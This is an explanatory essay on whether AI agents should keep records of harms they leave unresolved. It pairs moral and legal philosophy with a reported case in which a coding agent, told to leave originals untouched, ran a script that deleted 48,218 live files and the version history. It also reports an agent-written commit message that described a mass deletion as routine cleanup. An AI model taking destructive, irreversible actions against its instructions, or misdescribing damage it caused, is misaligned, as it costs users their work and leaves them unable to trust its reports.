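# Should AI Agents Keep Track of Harms They Caused and Left Unresolved?

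## What is a moral remainder, and how can an AI agent leave one?

A moral remainder is any obligation, loss or unanswered claim that remains after an agent acts, even if the agent acted rightly. Philosophers have mostly discussed moral remainders in people, such as someone who breaks a promise for a good reason, or who can save one child but not two. The same issue now arises with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of those actions do damage that outlasts the task. The practical question is whether the agent should then carry a record of the damage into its later work.

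In one such case, made public in September 2026, a programmer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* presented this as an allegation, and the Reddit post has since disappeared. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, adds that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The details below therefore come from the programmer, though the news reports agree on them closely.

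The programmer needed to repair a set of programs for analysing historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the programmer told Claude Code to copy the relevant files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project. Claude Code found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote another to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These junctions led to the working files. By the programmer's own reconstruction, which Antipov relays, the script followed the links and deleted the files they led to, but left the links themselves in place. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror,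 as intended, and 48,218 were in the live project.

When the script had finished, the agent told the programmer, Craig, to stop and read, and then wrote the words quoted in the headline of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026). According to that headline and the headline of 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), the agent also apologised. But the message that 24 Канал, InternetUA and Antipov all quote contains a disclosure and no apology.

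After the disclosure, Craig knew what had happened, but the files were still missing and no remote repository held a current copy of the project. The version history was gone too, because the script had reached the data kept by Git, the program that stores successive versions of a project. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the history unrecoverable. The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, most of them blaming Craig for working without a remote backup. Some suggested recovery software or Windows shadow copies, but InternetUA reports no recovery. It was unclear whether Claude Code would have any information about the deletion the next time Craig opened it.

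The 48,218 files are missing whether or not the replies on Reddit are right about the backup. The replies may be right, and that would affect who was at fault and perhaps who should pay.

### Remainder, residue and repair

A moral residue is the lasting feeling, such as guilt or distress, that a remainder leaves in a person. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, for instance, counts both guilt and the belief that one ought to apologise or compensate somebody as residues. Keeping the terms separate is useful when discussing AI agents. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Bill is driving safely, within the speed limit and with the right of way, when a seven-year-old boy on a sled slides under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen him coming. Bill's lasting feelings about the death are residue. The remainder is the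 parents' loss and anything Bill might owe them, such as a visit or an explanation, and it would be the same even if he felt nothing.

We don't have to decide whether an AI agent is always as unfeeling as that driver to see that Craig's files are gone.

Repair is any action that responds to a past harm, such as disclosure, restoration, compensation, apology or changed conduct. An agent can do one of these without doing the others. Claude Code disclosed the deletion promptly and plainly, but the project was still ruined.

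### Where remainders come from

The most obvious source of a moral remainder is a wrongful or careless harm, such as the deletion. The agent had instructions to leave the originals alone, but it ran a script that could not distinguish a link from a folder.

Breaking a commitment can leave a moral remainder even when it was the right thing to do. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need. He thought that person should still make it up to whoever was counting on the promise. An AI agent could easily leave a remainder in the same way. Suppose it tells a supplier that an answer will come by Friday, and on Thursday its user moves it to something more urgent. The user may have been right to do so, but the supplier is still waiting for the answer the agent promised.

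The last source of moral remainders is a dilemma in which someone had to lose. In a moral dilemma, in the strict sense, an agent is required to do each of two things but cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato describes a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. This is not a strict dilemma, because keeping people safe clearly comes before returning the weapon, which can go back later. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. She owes the same duty equally to each child but cannot fulfill it for both. A hospital scheduling agent would face a much milder version if it had one operating slot left and two patients with equal claims to it. One of them would go home without an operation. Philosophers dispute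 whether an agent that makes a justified choice like this still owes anything, or only has something to regret.

The source of a remainder affects how easily anyone notices it. Software can already record errors, and an error log might well catch a careless deletion. But a system that looked only for malfunctions would miss the supplier's unanswered message, which a program would not detect as an error, and the remainder left by the scheduling agent, whose run would end with a success message.

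### How an agent works, and where knowledge of a harm gets lost

An AI agent runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a company sets by training. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so nothing that happened on Craig's machine in those 103 seconds changed them. The event can affect weights only if the company later trains a model on some record of it.

Software around the model gives it tools and controls what text it sees. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the result as a loop in which the model gathers information, acts through a tool, checks what happened and repeats, sometimes for dozens of actions. One continuous run of this loop is a session. During a session, the model works from a limited stretch of text called the context window, which holds the conversation, the files it has read and the output of its commands. The model can take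 the harm into account while that text includes it. A new session begins with a fresh window and none of the earlier conversation. Craig could reopen the old session, but if he started a new one, "I broke something" would not be in the model's context window.

An agent can also lose information before a session ends. When its context window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic says the summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. An instruction to leave the original files alone could be lost this way, and so could an admission of damage from the first hour of a long job, unless the user has told the software what its summaries must preserve. The main agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns only a summary of its work. If the subagent deletes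 the wrong folder and leaves that out of its summary, the main agent can't disclose the deletion because it doesn't know about it.

What carries over from one session to the next is the memory store, text or data saved outside the model for later sessions to read. In Claude Code it consists of instruction files, which the user writes, and notes that the agent writes for itself. The documentation that Anthropic publishes on memory lists four kinds of note:

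- the user's role, expertise and preferences
- corrections from the user, and approaches the user has confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions
- where to find information outside the project

None of the kinds of memory is specifically for harms the agent has caused. The agent might save a deletion as ongoing work if it is still trying to restore the files, or as a correction if the user complains. But the agent decides what to save, based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation. That test favors lessons over records of unresolved harm. "Check for junctions before deleting a folder" is obviously useful next time, whereas "Craig is still missing 48,218 files" is useful only if somebody intends to act on it. Anthropic's advice to users also favors lessons. It suggests adding a line to the instruction file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time.

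Even if an agent records a harm, a later session may not read the note. Each session loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's index of notes, whichever comes first. The details are in separate files, which the agent must choose to open. As the index nears its limit, the software reminds the agent to merge or drop stale entries, and a six-month-old note could look stale even if nobody has repaired the harm. The notes also stay on one machine, so a session on another computer or in the cloud starts without them. The user can edit or delete any note at any time.

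Logs are software's records of what an agent did, and they are more complete than the notes. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a transcript on the user's machine. The transcript is stored outside the project folder, so a script can wipe the project without deleting the transcript. But a new session does not load it, and the software deletes old transcripts after a set period.

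An accurate log can also hide the harm. In *Claude Code ate my repo*, spikelab describes a project in which automatic scripts saved the agent's work to Git and a language model wrote a description of each save. Git's index, its list of tracked files, became corrupted and vanished. The next automatic save created a new index with only one file in it, so Git recorded all the others as deleted, 875 in total. The model described this save as "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files". spikelab says the description matched the recorded changes, but anyone skimming the history would have mistaken a catastrophe for routine cleanup.

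Some mistakes can be undone before they leave a remainder. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. But Anthropic notes that these snapshots cannot undo actions on remote systems, which would include the nine-second deletion of a company database described in Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*.

Who knows about a harm also depends on who holds which role. The developer is the company that trains the model, the operator is the party that deploys it, and the user is the person it works for. In the September case, Anthropic was the developer, and Craig was the operator, the user and the person who suffered the loss. This made disclosure easy, because the agent was already talking to the one person who needed to know. When an airline runs a booking agent on another company's model, the three roles belong to different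 parties. The airline holds the logs, the developer may never hear of the incident, and the customer with the cancelled seat knows about the harm but cannot see how it happened. The supplier waiting for Friday's answer has none of these roles.

### Four things "keeping track" could mean

Someone who says an agent should keep track of the harm it has done may only want a log that other people can read. The agent wouldn't have to do anything, or even know that the log exists. Craig's transcript would be enough, for as long as the software kept it. An investigator could use it to find exactly which command did the damage, while the agent went on in its next session as if nothing had happened.

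A memory that the agent itself reads can change what the agent does next, though it may not do so reliably. Claude Code treats its notes and instruction files as context rather than as enforced rules. Anthropic tells users to set up a hook, a command that the software runs automatically at a fixed point, if they want to block an action regardless of what the model decides. An agent can also know about a harm without being required to do anything about it. It could start each session by reading an accurate note about Craig's files and then move on to other work.

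A standing obligation to act closes that gap. It requires a specific action (searching the shadow copies, telling Craig what turned up) and stays open until someone has done it or has good reason to give up. The obligation need not fall on the agent that caused the harm. A company could assign it to an employee in its list of open tasks, and the agent might never see it.

The last possibility is a guilt-like state, which in a machine would be a signal that rises when the agent does harm and changes what it does next, whether or not the agent feels anything. Such a signal could work without any record of what the agent did. For a month, it might make an agent slower to delete folders, even if the agent couldn't say whose folders it had deleted or what it still owed their owners.

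Whether an agent should keep track of its harms may depend on which of these separate proposals is meant. A company could keep the log in every case, let the user decide whether the agent keeps the memory, assign the obligation to an employee, and reject artificial guilt.

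## Does a justified choice leave something still owed?

An agent has an obligation to repair a harm only if someone still has a claim to the repair. Few people would doubt that someone does after a careless deletion. It is less clear when the agent chose well and still left somebody worse off, as when the scheduling agent gives its last operating slot to one of two patients with equal claims. If a justified choice leaves nothing owed, the agent can forget the second patient as soon as it fills the slot. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly by asking whether people who make such choices are right to feel guilty afterwards.

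### The argument from moral residue

Bernard Williams opened the modern debate in 1965 with *Ethical Consistency*, an essay that compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. Someone who finds that two of their beliefs conflict and works out which one is false stops believing it. But someone who wants both to live by the sea and to work in the city can take a city job and still want to live by the sea. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire, in that an obligation may survive a person's decision not to act on it, and the person may reasonably regret not having met it. *Law's regret* (2022) traces the concept of a moral remainder to this essay.

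Ruth Barcan Marcus made a related case in 1980, and the two essays are the best-known sources of the argument from moral residue. Its usual example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces to avenge his brother and fight an evil, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. He will feel guilty either way, for abandoning her if he leaves or for leaving the fighting to others if he stays. Sophie, who has to choose between her children in the camp, will also feel guilty whichever she chooses, and we would think something was morally wrong with her if she didn't.

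As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays it out, the argument needs four claims about such a person:

- They feel guilt or remorse after acting.
- That feeling is fitting.
- They would also have felt it if they had made the other choice.
- It would have been just as fitting then.

Defenders of the argument add that guilt is fitting only when a person has done something wrong. It follows that the student does wrong whichever way he chooses, so he faces a genuine dilemma. On this account, he still owes his mother something because he wronged her, even though his only alternative was to commit a different wrong.

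### The price of accepting dilemmas

Opponents reply that a genuine dilemma conflicts with two principles that most people find obvious. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (McConnell, 1978) derives the contradiction in seven lines. Let O(A) mean that an agent ought, all things considered, to do A. For the scheduling agent, A could be giving the slot to the first patient, and B could be giving it to the second.

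1. O(A).
2. O(B).
3. The agent cannot do both A and B.
4. If O(A and B), then the agent can do both A and B.
5. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).
6. So O(A and B), from lines 1, 2 and 5.
7. But it is false that O(A and B), from lines 3 and 4.

Lines 1 to 3 state that there is a dilemma. Line 4 applies the principle that "ought" implies "can". Line 5 applies agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so we must reject either the dilemma or one of the two principles. McConnell and Earl Conee deny that there are dilemmas. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg accepted dilemmas and rejected "ought implies can". Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration, so that Sartre's student ought to enlist and ought to stay at home, but it is false that he ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency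 and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's picture of moral conflict but calls rejecting agglomeration in every case too crude. For example, someone who ought to lock the door and ought to turn off the oven presumably ought to do both.

The encyclopedia also gives an argument whose principles are harder to reject. Giving the slot to the second patient means not giving it to the first. If an obligation to do something extends to whatever doing it involves, the agent ought not to give the slot to the first patient. But the agent also ought to give the slot to the first patient, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas usually answer that an obligation to do something doesn't extend to everything it involves.

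Conee found the idea of two conflicting absolute obligations "absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible". Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, agrees that there are no dilemmas but doubts that logic can prove it, because a defender of dilemmas can reasonably reject one principle in each proof. Marcus answered the charge of inconsistency differently, arguing that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. A hospital with enough operating slots would be such a world, but showing that the rules are consistent does not help the patient who went home.

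As Greenspan explains Marcus's defence, a moral code that can produce dilemmas also needs a second-order principle that people should avoid getting into them. A hospital that is repeatedly one slot short should change how it books operations, but its staff can only discover the pattern if somebody counts the occasions. Marcus's defence therefore gives a reason to record hard choices even if nobody did wrong in making them. Greenspan doubts that a doctor who can treat only one of two equally needy patients is guilty whichever one the doctor treats.

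Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist would say that both that doctor and the scheduling agent have a duty to help one patient or the other. If two people are drowning and a bystander can reach only one, few of us would say that the bystander does wrong by saving either. On this view, the scheduling agent met its obligation in full, and any claim the second patient still has on the hospital must come from something other than an unmet duty.

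### What a bad feeling can prove

McConnell and Conee also object that the argument from moral residue assumes its conclusion. Regret is fitting whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have prevented it, whereas remorse and guilt are fitting only if the person did wrong. Everyone agrees that Sartre's student should feel bad in some way. But insisting that he should feel guilt, when regret would also fit, assumes that he did wrong, which the argument was supposed to show. In Edmund Santurri's example, an army medic on a battlefield has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life, with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she will be justified in thinking that she did nothing wrong.

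Szigeti argues in *Sentimentalism and Moral Dilemmas* that examining people's feelings more closely couldn't decide between guilt and regret. Suppose psychologists found that people in Sophie's position feel something measurably different from ordinary guilt. Those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist would call it regret. Defenders of dilemmas could answer that guilt was the fitting response and that Sophie's emotions were mistaken, perhaps because of stress. Since emotions can be mistaken, describing Sophie's feelings can't establish which feelings she ought to have.

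McConnell's own argument against dilemmas is that people in the student's position ask for advice beforehand and wonder afterwards whether they chose correctly. A student who knows he is in a real dilemma has nothing to wonder about, because he has certainly failed to do something he ought to have done. A defender can reply that nobody can tell a real dilemma from an apparent one at the time. McConnell answers that people must then treat every conflict as if it had a right answer, which is how they would behave if there were no dilemmas. That seems to me a better argument about how to deliberate than about whether dilemmas exist. But it does suggest another use for a record, because a reviewer who can see how an agent made a hard choice may find that one option was better after all.

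Other critics dispute the assumption that guilt and apology require wrongdoing. McConnell gives the example of Bill, a careful driver who killed a boy on a sled. Bill feels something very like guilt, which Williams called agent-regret. If Bill announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology, he might be right on the facts, but it is hard to imagine a person being so detached about a death he had caused. Human emotions don't exactly match degrees of responsibility, and they can even outlast the belief that an act is wrong. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* describes a man who no longer sees anything wrong with eating pork but may still feel guilty when he orders a Cuban sandwich, even though he owes nobody anything for it. If guilt can arise so easily, it is weak evidence of a wrong or a debt.

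Apologies and amends, however, can have grounds of their own. Simon Blackburn imagines a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda, but who will probably still talk to Belinda, encourage her and give her some tips. Sayre-McCord points out that a person can owe an apology for disappointing someone's legitimate expectations, even when disappointing them was right. He borrows the word "piacular" from Adam Smith, who applied it to people like Oedipus and Jocasta. Smith thought they had offended out of ignorance and were not guilty, but still had something to atone for.

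The critics have a good case against inferring wrongdoing from guilt, but several of them make it with examples of people who acted rightly and still had amends to make. These examples also apply more easily to software than the argument from moral residue does. That argument begins with an agent that feels guilt, but a supplier is still waiting for its answer whether or not the program feels guilt.

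### What opponents of dilemmas still accept

Ross's theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930) rules out genuine dilemmas but allows that a justified choice can leave a moral remainder. A promise creates a prima facie duty, which a person ought to carry out unless a weightier duty competes with it. Breaking a promise in order to help someone in distress tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, and tends to be right because it relieves distress. The act is right on balance, but because it still breaks a promise, Ross thought that the promise-breaker would feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and would still have a duty to make amends.

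The source of that further duty is less clear. Ross's list of basic duties includes reparation, but he defines it as a duty arising from a previous wrongful act, and this breach was not wrongful. The most likely source is the promise itself, if it still binds the agent somewhat after the decision to break it. This is close to what John Gardner later called the continuity thesis. The agent that missed its Friday deadline would then still owe the supplier something on Saturday, though a short message with a new date might be enough.

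Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights*, reached a similar result about property in 1977. A child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on the back porch of someone who is out of town and can't be contacted. Thomson thinks rescuers may break the box open. They infringe the owner's rights, because the owner has a right that they not do this, but they don't violate those rights, because they don't act wrongly. Her evidence for the infringement is that the rescuers must afterwards offer to pay at least part of the cost of the box and the drug, though the owner may decline the money. Thomson asks why they would have to pay if the owner had no right in the matter.

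Thomson was arguing with Robert Nozick, who treated rights as "side constraints", limits on what people may do to one another even for the sake of a greater good. Nozick left open whether a constraint could be overridden to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Thomson suspected that he sometimes treated property rights as absolute. If they were, the rescuers could not save the child without acting wrongly, whereas under her distinction they can act rightly and still owe money.

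Some philosophers explain the same cases without any remainder. In an example of Joel Feinberg's, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and survives. Shafer-Landau infers that the owner's right to the cabin already contained an exception for emergencies, so the hiker didn't infringe it. But most people think the hiker should pay for the broken window, and it is hard to see why she should if she infringed no right. Feinberg raised a different objection, that nobody has ever written out a single right with all its exceptions.

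*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford, 2025) raises a more awkward problem for Thomson's side. An unforeseeable glitch makes a woman's computer send an email from her account, giving a man permission to do something that then causes her a great loss. She never consented, so he infringed her claim, but he was as careful as anyone could reasonably expect. Spafford thinks it would be unfair to make him bear the loss, and concludes that infringing a claim does not by itself create a special duty to compensate. (Thomson's later work also made an exception for blameless infringements.) An AI agent that acted on a mistaken instruction from a real account could easily be in his position. Still, Spafford's argument is about who should bear the loss. The woman has lost just as much even if the man owes her nothing, and it might be fair for other people to share the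 loss with her.

Virtue ethics, which judges acts by what a person of good character would do, readily allows that a justified choice can leave something owed. Hursthouse (1995), in *Fallacies and moral dilemmas*, complained that utilitarians and duty-based theorists argue over how to resolve a dilemma and overlook the possibility of resolving it "with remainder". In her later chapter *Resolvable Dilemmas*, she finds the same gap in applied ethics, where writers ask only which of two acts is right. One hard case in that literature is whether a doctor should lie to a woman in intensive care about being the only member of her family to survive a car accident. If the doctor should lie tonight, somebody will still have to tell her the truth, and the doctor on the next shift needs to know that she hasn't been told.

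In all of these cases something can still be done, such as sending the message, paying for the window or telling the patient. Lisa Tessman is more concerned with losses that nothing can make good. She calls a moral requirement non-negotiable if no other good can make up for failing to meet it. *Solace for Unwitting and Unwilling Wrongdoers*, her essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes parents who can afford treatment for only one of their two chronically ill children, and an aid worker who has handed out all his supplies and has to turn away dozens of people still in line. Tessman thinks these people remain bound by requirements they cannot meet, so she rejects "ought implies can". In her view, people build morality out of what they care about, and they often care about more than they can protect. She thinks friends should tell such people that they are responsible for a wrong, but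 that their integrity and dignity are intact.

Tessman relies heavily on how failure feels, and Szigeti's warning about emotions applies to her as well. The parents might feel bound by an impossible requirement that doesn't actually bind them. But even a reader who thinks the parents did nothing wrong can accept the part of her account that says one child is still ill and no kindness to the other makes up for that.

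### The case for a clean slate

The best case against remainders starts from the fact that nobody can change the past. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can care about Craig's missing files because someone might still recover them, and about the script that deleted them because a similar script might run tomorrow. Beyond that, it doesn't matter that a particular agent caused the loss. Suppose a technician has one free hour, and could recover either a few of Craig's files or many more belonging to a stranger whose disk failed. If each file matters equally to its owner, the consequentialist would give the hour to the stranger. Helping Craig instead, because the agent owes him, would leave people worse off overall.

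Ross complained that this kind of theory reduces our neighbours to "possible beneficiaries" and ignores that they may also be people to whom we have made promises or owe debts. In his example, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross was sure that we would not think one extra unit enough to justify breaking the promise. A consequentialist can answer that we think so only because we know how useful it is for people to trust promises. I don't think either side can prove the other wrong, but Ross's view is closer to how most people treat their own promises.

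Consequentialists have a stronger objection to guilt than to records. Vilhauer observes that remorse sometimes improves behaviour and sometimes doesn't, so its results cannot fully justify it. Mason (2015), in *What is the Virtuous Emotional Response to our Wrongdoing?*, accepts that feeling bad may only make things worse, but argues that we should feel bad anyway as a form of respect. A consequentialist can defend a written entry about Craig's files without appealing to respect. The entry takes up some storage and a little space in a context window, and without it nobody would know which files to look for. That gives a consequentialist reason to keep it for as long as it helps someone repair the loss or prevent another.

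Consequentialists and Thomson would disagree about when to close the entry. For a consequentialist, it can be closed once the burden of further repair would outweigh the benefit and the agent's developers have learned what they can from the accident. Craig's opinion would matter only as evidence of how much the files were worth to him. On Thomson's view, Craig has a say in the decision itself. If the agent infringed his rights, whoever is responsible must make him an offer, and he may accept it or let them off. They can't excuse themselves just because the repair has become inconvenient.

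Thomas E. Hill Jr. gives a different reason for looking forward. He grants that people are imperfect and often guilty, but holds that morality calls on each of them "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on". Hill was writing about people who get themselves into trouble, for instance by making two promises they know they can't both keep. He thinks such a person still has a right course of action, however badly they behaved in getting there. His view could easily be used to argue that an agent should start every session with a clean slate, since its job is to do the next task well and its old failures are irrelevant.

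But acting rightly from now on requires knowing how things stand now. Someone who has promised the same Saturday to two friends and forgotten both promises will not call either friend to explain, and may well make a third promise for that day. An AI agent that starts a new session without its earlier conversation is in much the same position, though it forgets by design. Hill's principle therefore gives an agent a reason to keep a list of open commitments and unrepaired harms. The principle does count against keeping a running tally of past failures for the agent to judge itself by, because the tally does not change what the agent should do next.

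Suppose the second patient in the operating slot example comes back the following week, and a new patient with the same medical need also wants the only slot. A consequentialist would see a reason to favour the returning patient only if waiting had made her worse or passing her over twice would damage trust in the hospital. Someone who thinks the hospital overrode her claim the first time can say it owes her something, and that giving her the slot is the obvious way to make up for it. Both would need to know that she had been passed over before, if only to find out whether the wait had harmed her.

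If she died during that week, the hospital could no longer give her a slot. The consequentialist would close the entry once the hospital had learned what it could about its scheduling, while Tessman would say that nothing could settle it. Her family might still ask how the hospital had chosen between the two patients, and without a record it could not tell them.

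## How can a duty outlast its own breach?

If an agent promises to send a supplier an answer by Friday and misses the deadline, the duty to answer by Friday seems to be over, because the agent can no longer fulfill it. Legal philosophers have developed the most detailed explanations of why the agent may still owe the supplier something, because courts order people every day to pay for their breaches and those orders need a justification.

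### The reasons behind a duty

The most discussed explanation comes from John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford. In *What is Tort Law For?* (2011), he asks why people who wrongfully injure others or damage their property should have to pay for the loss. One familiar answer is deterrence, since people take more care if they expect to pay for accidents. Gardner accepts that deterrence is part of the law's purpose, but he doesn't think it can explain the moral duty. Deterrence works only if people commonly pay. If it were the only reason to make amends, people would have less reason to do so as fewer others did, and a society could free itself from the duty by ignoring it.

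Gardner's own answer starts with an example from Neil MacCormick. A father promises to take his children to the beach today, but one of his students gets into serious trouble, and only the father can help. He is right to break the promise, but he now has to take the children at the next suitable opportunity, even if he makes no second promise. If the broken promise no longer mattered, it would be hard to explain why this particular man owes these particular children a trip to the beach rather than something else.

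The father's new obligation is different from the old one, because Gardner identifies an obligation by the action it requires, and going to the beach tomorrow is a different action from going today. An obligation is also all or nothing, so the father either took the children on the promised day or he didn't. But a person can partly satisfy the reasons for an obligation, such as sparing the children a disappointment. The father didn't satisfy those reasons when he broke his promise, so they still apply. Since the promised day has passed, they now count in favour of whatever comes closest to satisfying them. That might be going to the beach tomorrow, or to the ice rink if there is no sunny day soon.

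This is the continuity thesis. It implies a rule that Gardner calls "obligation-in, obligation-out": reasons strong enough to create the first obligation are, other things being equal, strong enough to create a second one to do the next best thing. In a later book, which Psarras quotes, Gardner puts it as a question to ask after any wrong: "what is the best conformity with those reasons that is still available?"

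He also gives the example of a bus passenger who should pay before travelling but, through some confusion with the driver, travels further than she has paid for. She can no longer pay in advance. But one reason for the rule was that the bus company should get paid for its services, and she can still act on that reason by giving the driver the difference at the end or sending it in from home. Other reasons may outweigh this one, for instance if the sum is tiny and paying it would take a lot of paperwork.

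When someone can no longer do what a duty required, the next best thing is often to pay money. Most duties in tort law are duties not to do something, and once someone is hurt, the duty not to hurt them can no longer be met. But if one reason not to injure people is that injuries make their lives worse, then paying for their medical bills and lost wages comes closest to what the duty was for. A seller who misses a delivery can still deliver late, but courts tend to award money even then. They can supervise a payment more easily than a delivery, and two parties who have fallen out may not want to work together again.

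Craig told Claude Code to leave his original files alone, presumably because he wanted to keep using his project. On Gardner's account, the closest Claude Code could come to following that instruction after the deletion would be to recover the files' contents or, failing that, to help him rebuild them.

The second obligation arises whether or not the breach was justified. MacCormick noticed that the possibility of repair can even help justify the breach. The father may let his children down today because he can take them to the beach tomorrow, whereas the student can't wait a day. An AI agent could reason the same way when two commitments clash, and break the one that it can make good later. But that justification depends on someone making it good, so an agent that forgets the broken commitment overnight loses much of its excuse for breaking it.

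### Three versions of the thesis

Other philosophers agree that something continues after a breach but disagree about what. Steel (2020), in *Compensation and Continuity*, distinguishes three views, in which the duty, the right or the reasons continue, and argues that each is defensible when properly stated.

Ernest Weinrib holds that the original duty itself continues. Otherwise, he says, people could discharge their duties by breaching them, which would be absurd. Gregory Keating, reviewing an earlier draft of Steel's article for Jotwell, replies that a breach might end a duty without discharging it, by making it impossible to perform. Steel's draft gives the example of a duty to keep information confidential, which ends once the information is no longer secret. A defender of Weinrib can answer by describing the duty more abstractly. Someone who has carelessly broken another person's arm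 can't perform the duty not to break it, but still has a duty to respect that person's physical integrity. It is then less clear why that duty should require paying the injured person.

Arthur Ripstein holds that the victim's right continues after the breach. If a guest breaks a host's table, the host still has a right to a table, so the guest must repair or replace it. In the survey *Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice*, Fornaroli objects that this doesn't explain why the amount owed should depend on the size of the loss, which is often a matter of luck. In one example, a careless driver in a Ford Focus hits Mick Jagger's new Rolls-Royce and breaks Jagger's leg. The driver owes about £500,000 for the car and £2 million for a cancelled tour. With the same carelessness, he could have hit a pensioner in an old car and owed a small fraction of that. Luck can also affect how much harm software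 does. A script that follows links it should have ignored might delete an empty test folder or somebody's whole project.

Gardner's version, in which the reasons continue, accounts better for this. If the reason not to damage people's property is that they need it, then greater damage leaves more to make up for. According to Keating's Jotwell review, Steel also suggests that all three versions may rest on a more basic value that supports both the original duty and the duty to repair. The value of running one's own life is a reason not to injure people and to help an injured person recover. This would explain why sometimes nothing can be done to repair a breach. The owner of a wrecked table can buy another with the compensation, but if the victim is dead, there may be no way left to serve the value that made killing wrong.

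### Whether the thesis leaves out the wrong

Oberdiek (2024), in *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons*, writes that the most widespread criticism of the thesis is that Gardner fails to take seriously how the wrong itself helps justify the duty to make up for it. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, Stephen Smith, Victor Tadros and Charlie Webb have all made versions of this criticism.

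Keating illustrates their worry with a cyclist who passes a grove of peach trees, assumes the fruit is free to take, and bakes it into pies. The peaches belong to a farmer, who demands compensation. Everyone had a duty not to take the peaches, and everyone had the same reasons not to. But only the cyclist owes the farmer anything, and that must be because the cyclist took the peaches.

Tadros thinks that a person who fails in a duty has failed to respond properly to the value behind it, and that this failure creates a new duty with its own ground. Goldberg and Zipursky move further from Gardner's view. According to a review of their book *Recognizing Wrongs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they deny that a wrongdoer automatically has a duty to compensate. Instead, the wrong gives the victim a power to take the wrongdoer to court, which the victim may choose to use, and gives the wrongdoer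 a matching liability.

Fornaroli presses the objection with a variation on the beach example. Suppose there is no beach to go to tomorrow, so the father buys the children a present. It would be odd for him to say that he bought it because he had promised them the beach, when he bought it because he broke that promise. Similarly, someone who carelessly smashes a friend's porcelain dog and then apologises is responding to their own carelessness, not belatedly fulfilling the duty to be careful.

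Oberdiek defends the thesis against these critics, arguing that the original reasons persist and become grounds for a duty of redress. Fornaroli notes that Oberdiek also thinks this duty can still be owed to one particular person. Gardner had already said that a duty to correct arises on condition of the breach and by reason of it, so the wrong still has a role in his account. The wrong could determine who has to act and to whom they owe it, and the original reasons what would make up for it. The cyclist owes the farmer something because he took the peaches, and he owes her their price because she was growing them to sell. Steel likewise concludes, in Keating's summary, that continuity explains only some things about compensation.

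Fornaroli argues instead that people owe a correction when they have failed to show adequate concern for someone else as a moral equal. Whether they have failed depends on what they did, not on what they were thinking. A driver who honestly overrates his own skill and overtakes on a blind bend has still neglected other people. To correct this, the wrongdoer has to show the victim that they do count, and the standard way is to apologize. Who should pay for the damage is then mainly a question of how to share losses fairly, and the wrongdoer need not pay alone.

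Neglect can't explain the beach example, though. The father who went to help his student didn't neglect his children, and he still owes them a trip. Fornaroli accepts this and agrees that Gardner is probably right about promises, because someone who makes a promise has undertaken to do another person some good, and can often still do something close to it after breaking the promise. The two disagree about harms like the car crash, where nobody promised anything. So the continuity thesis is less disputed when an agent misses a promised delivery date than when it deletes somebody's files.

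### Chisholm's paradox

To give a machine a duty of this kind, programmers have to write it in a form the machine can use, and the most obvious form doesn't work. A duty to make up for a breach is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that takes effect because someone has violated another. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the usual logic of obligation goes wrong on a simple example:

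1. A certain man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. The man should have gone, but since he isn't going, he shouldn't keep his neighbours waiting.

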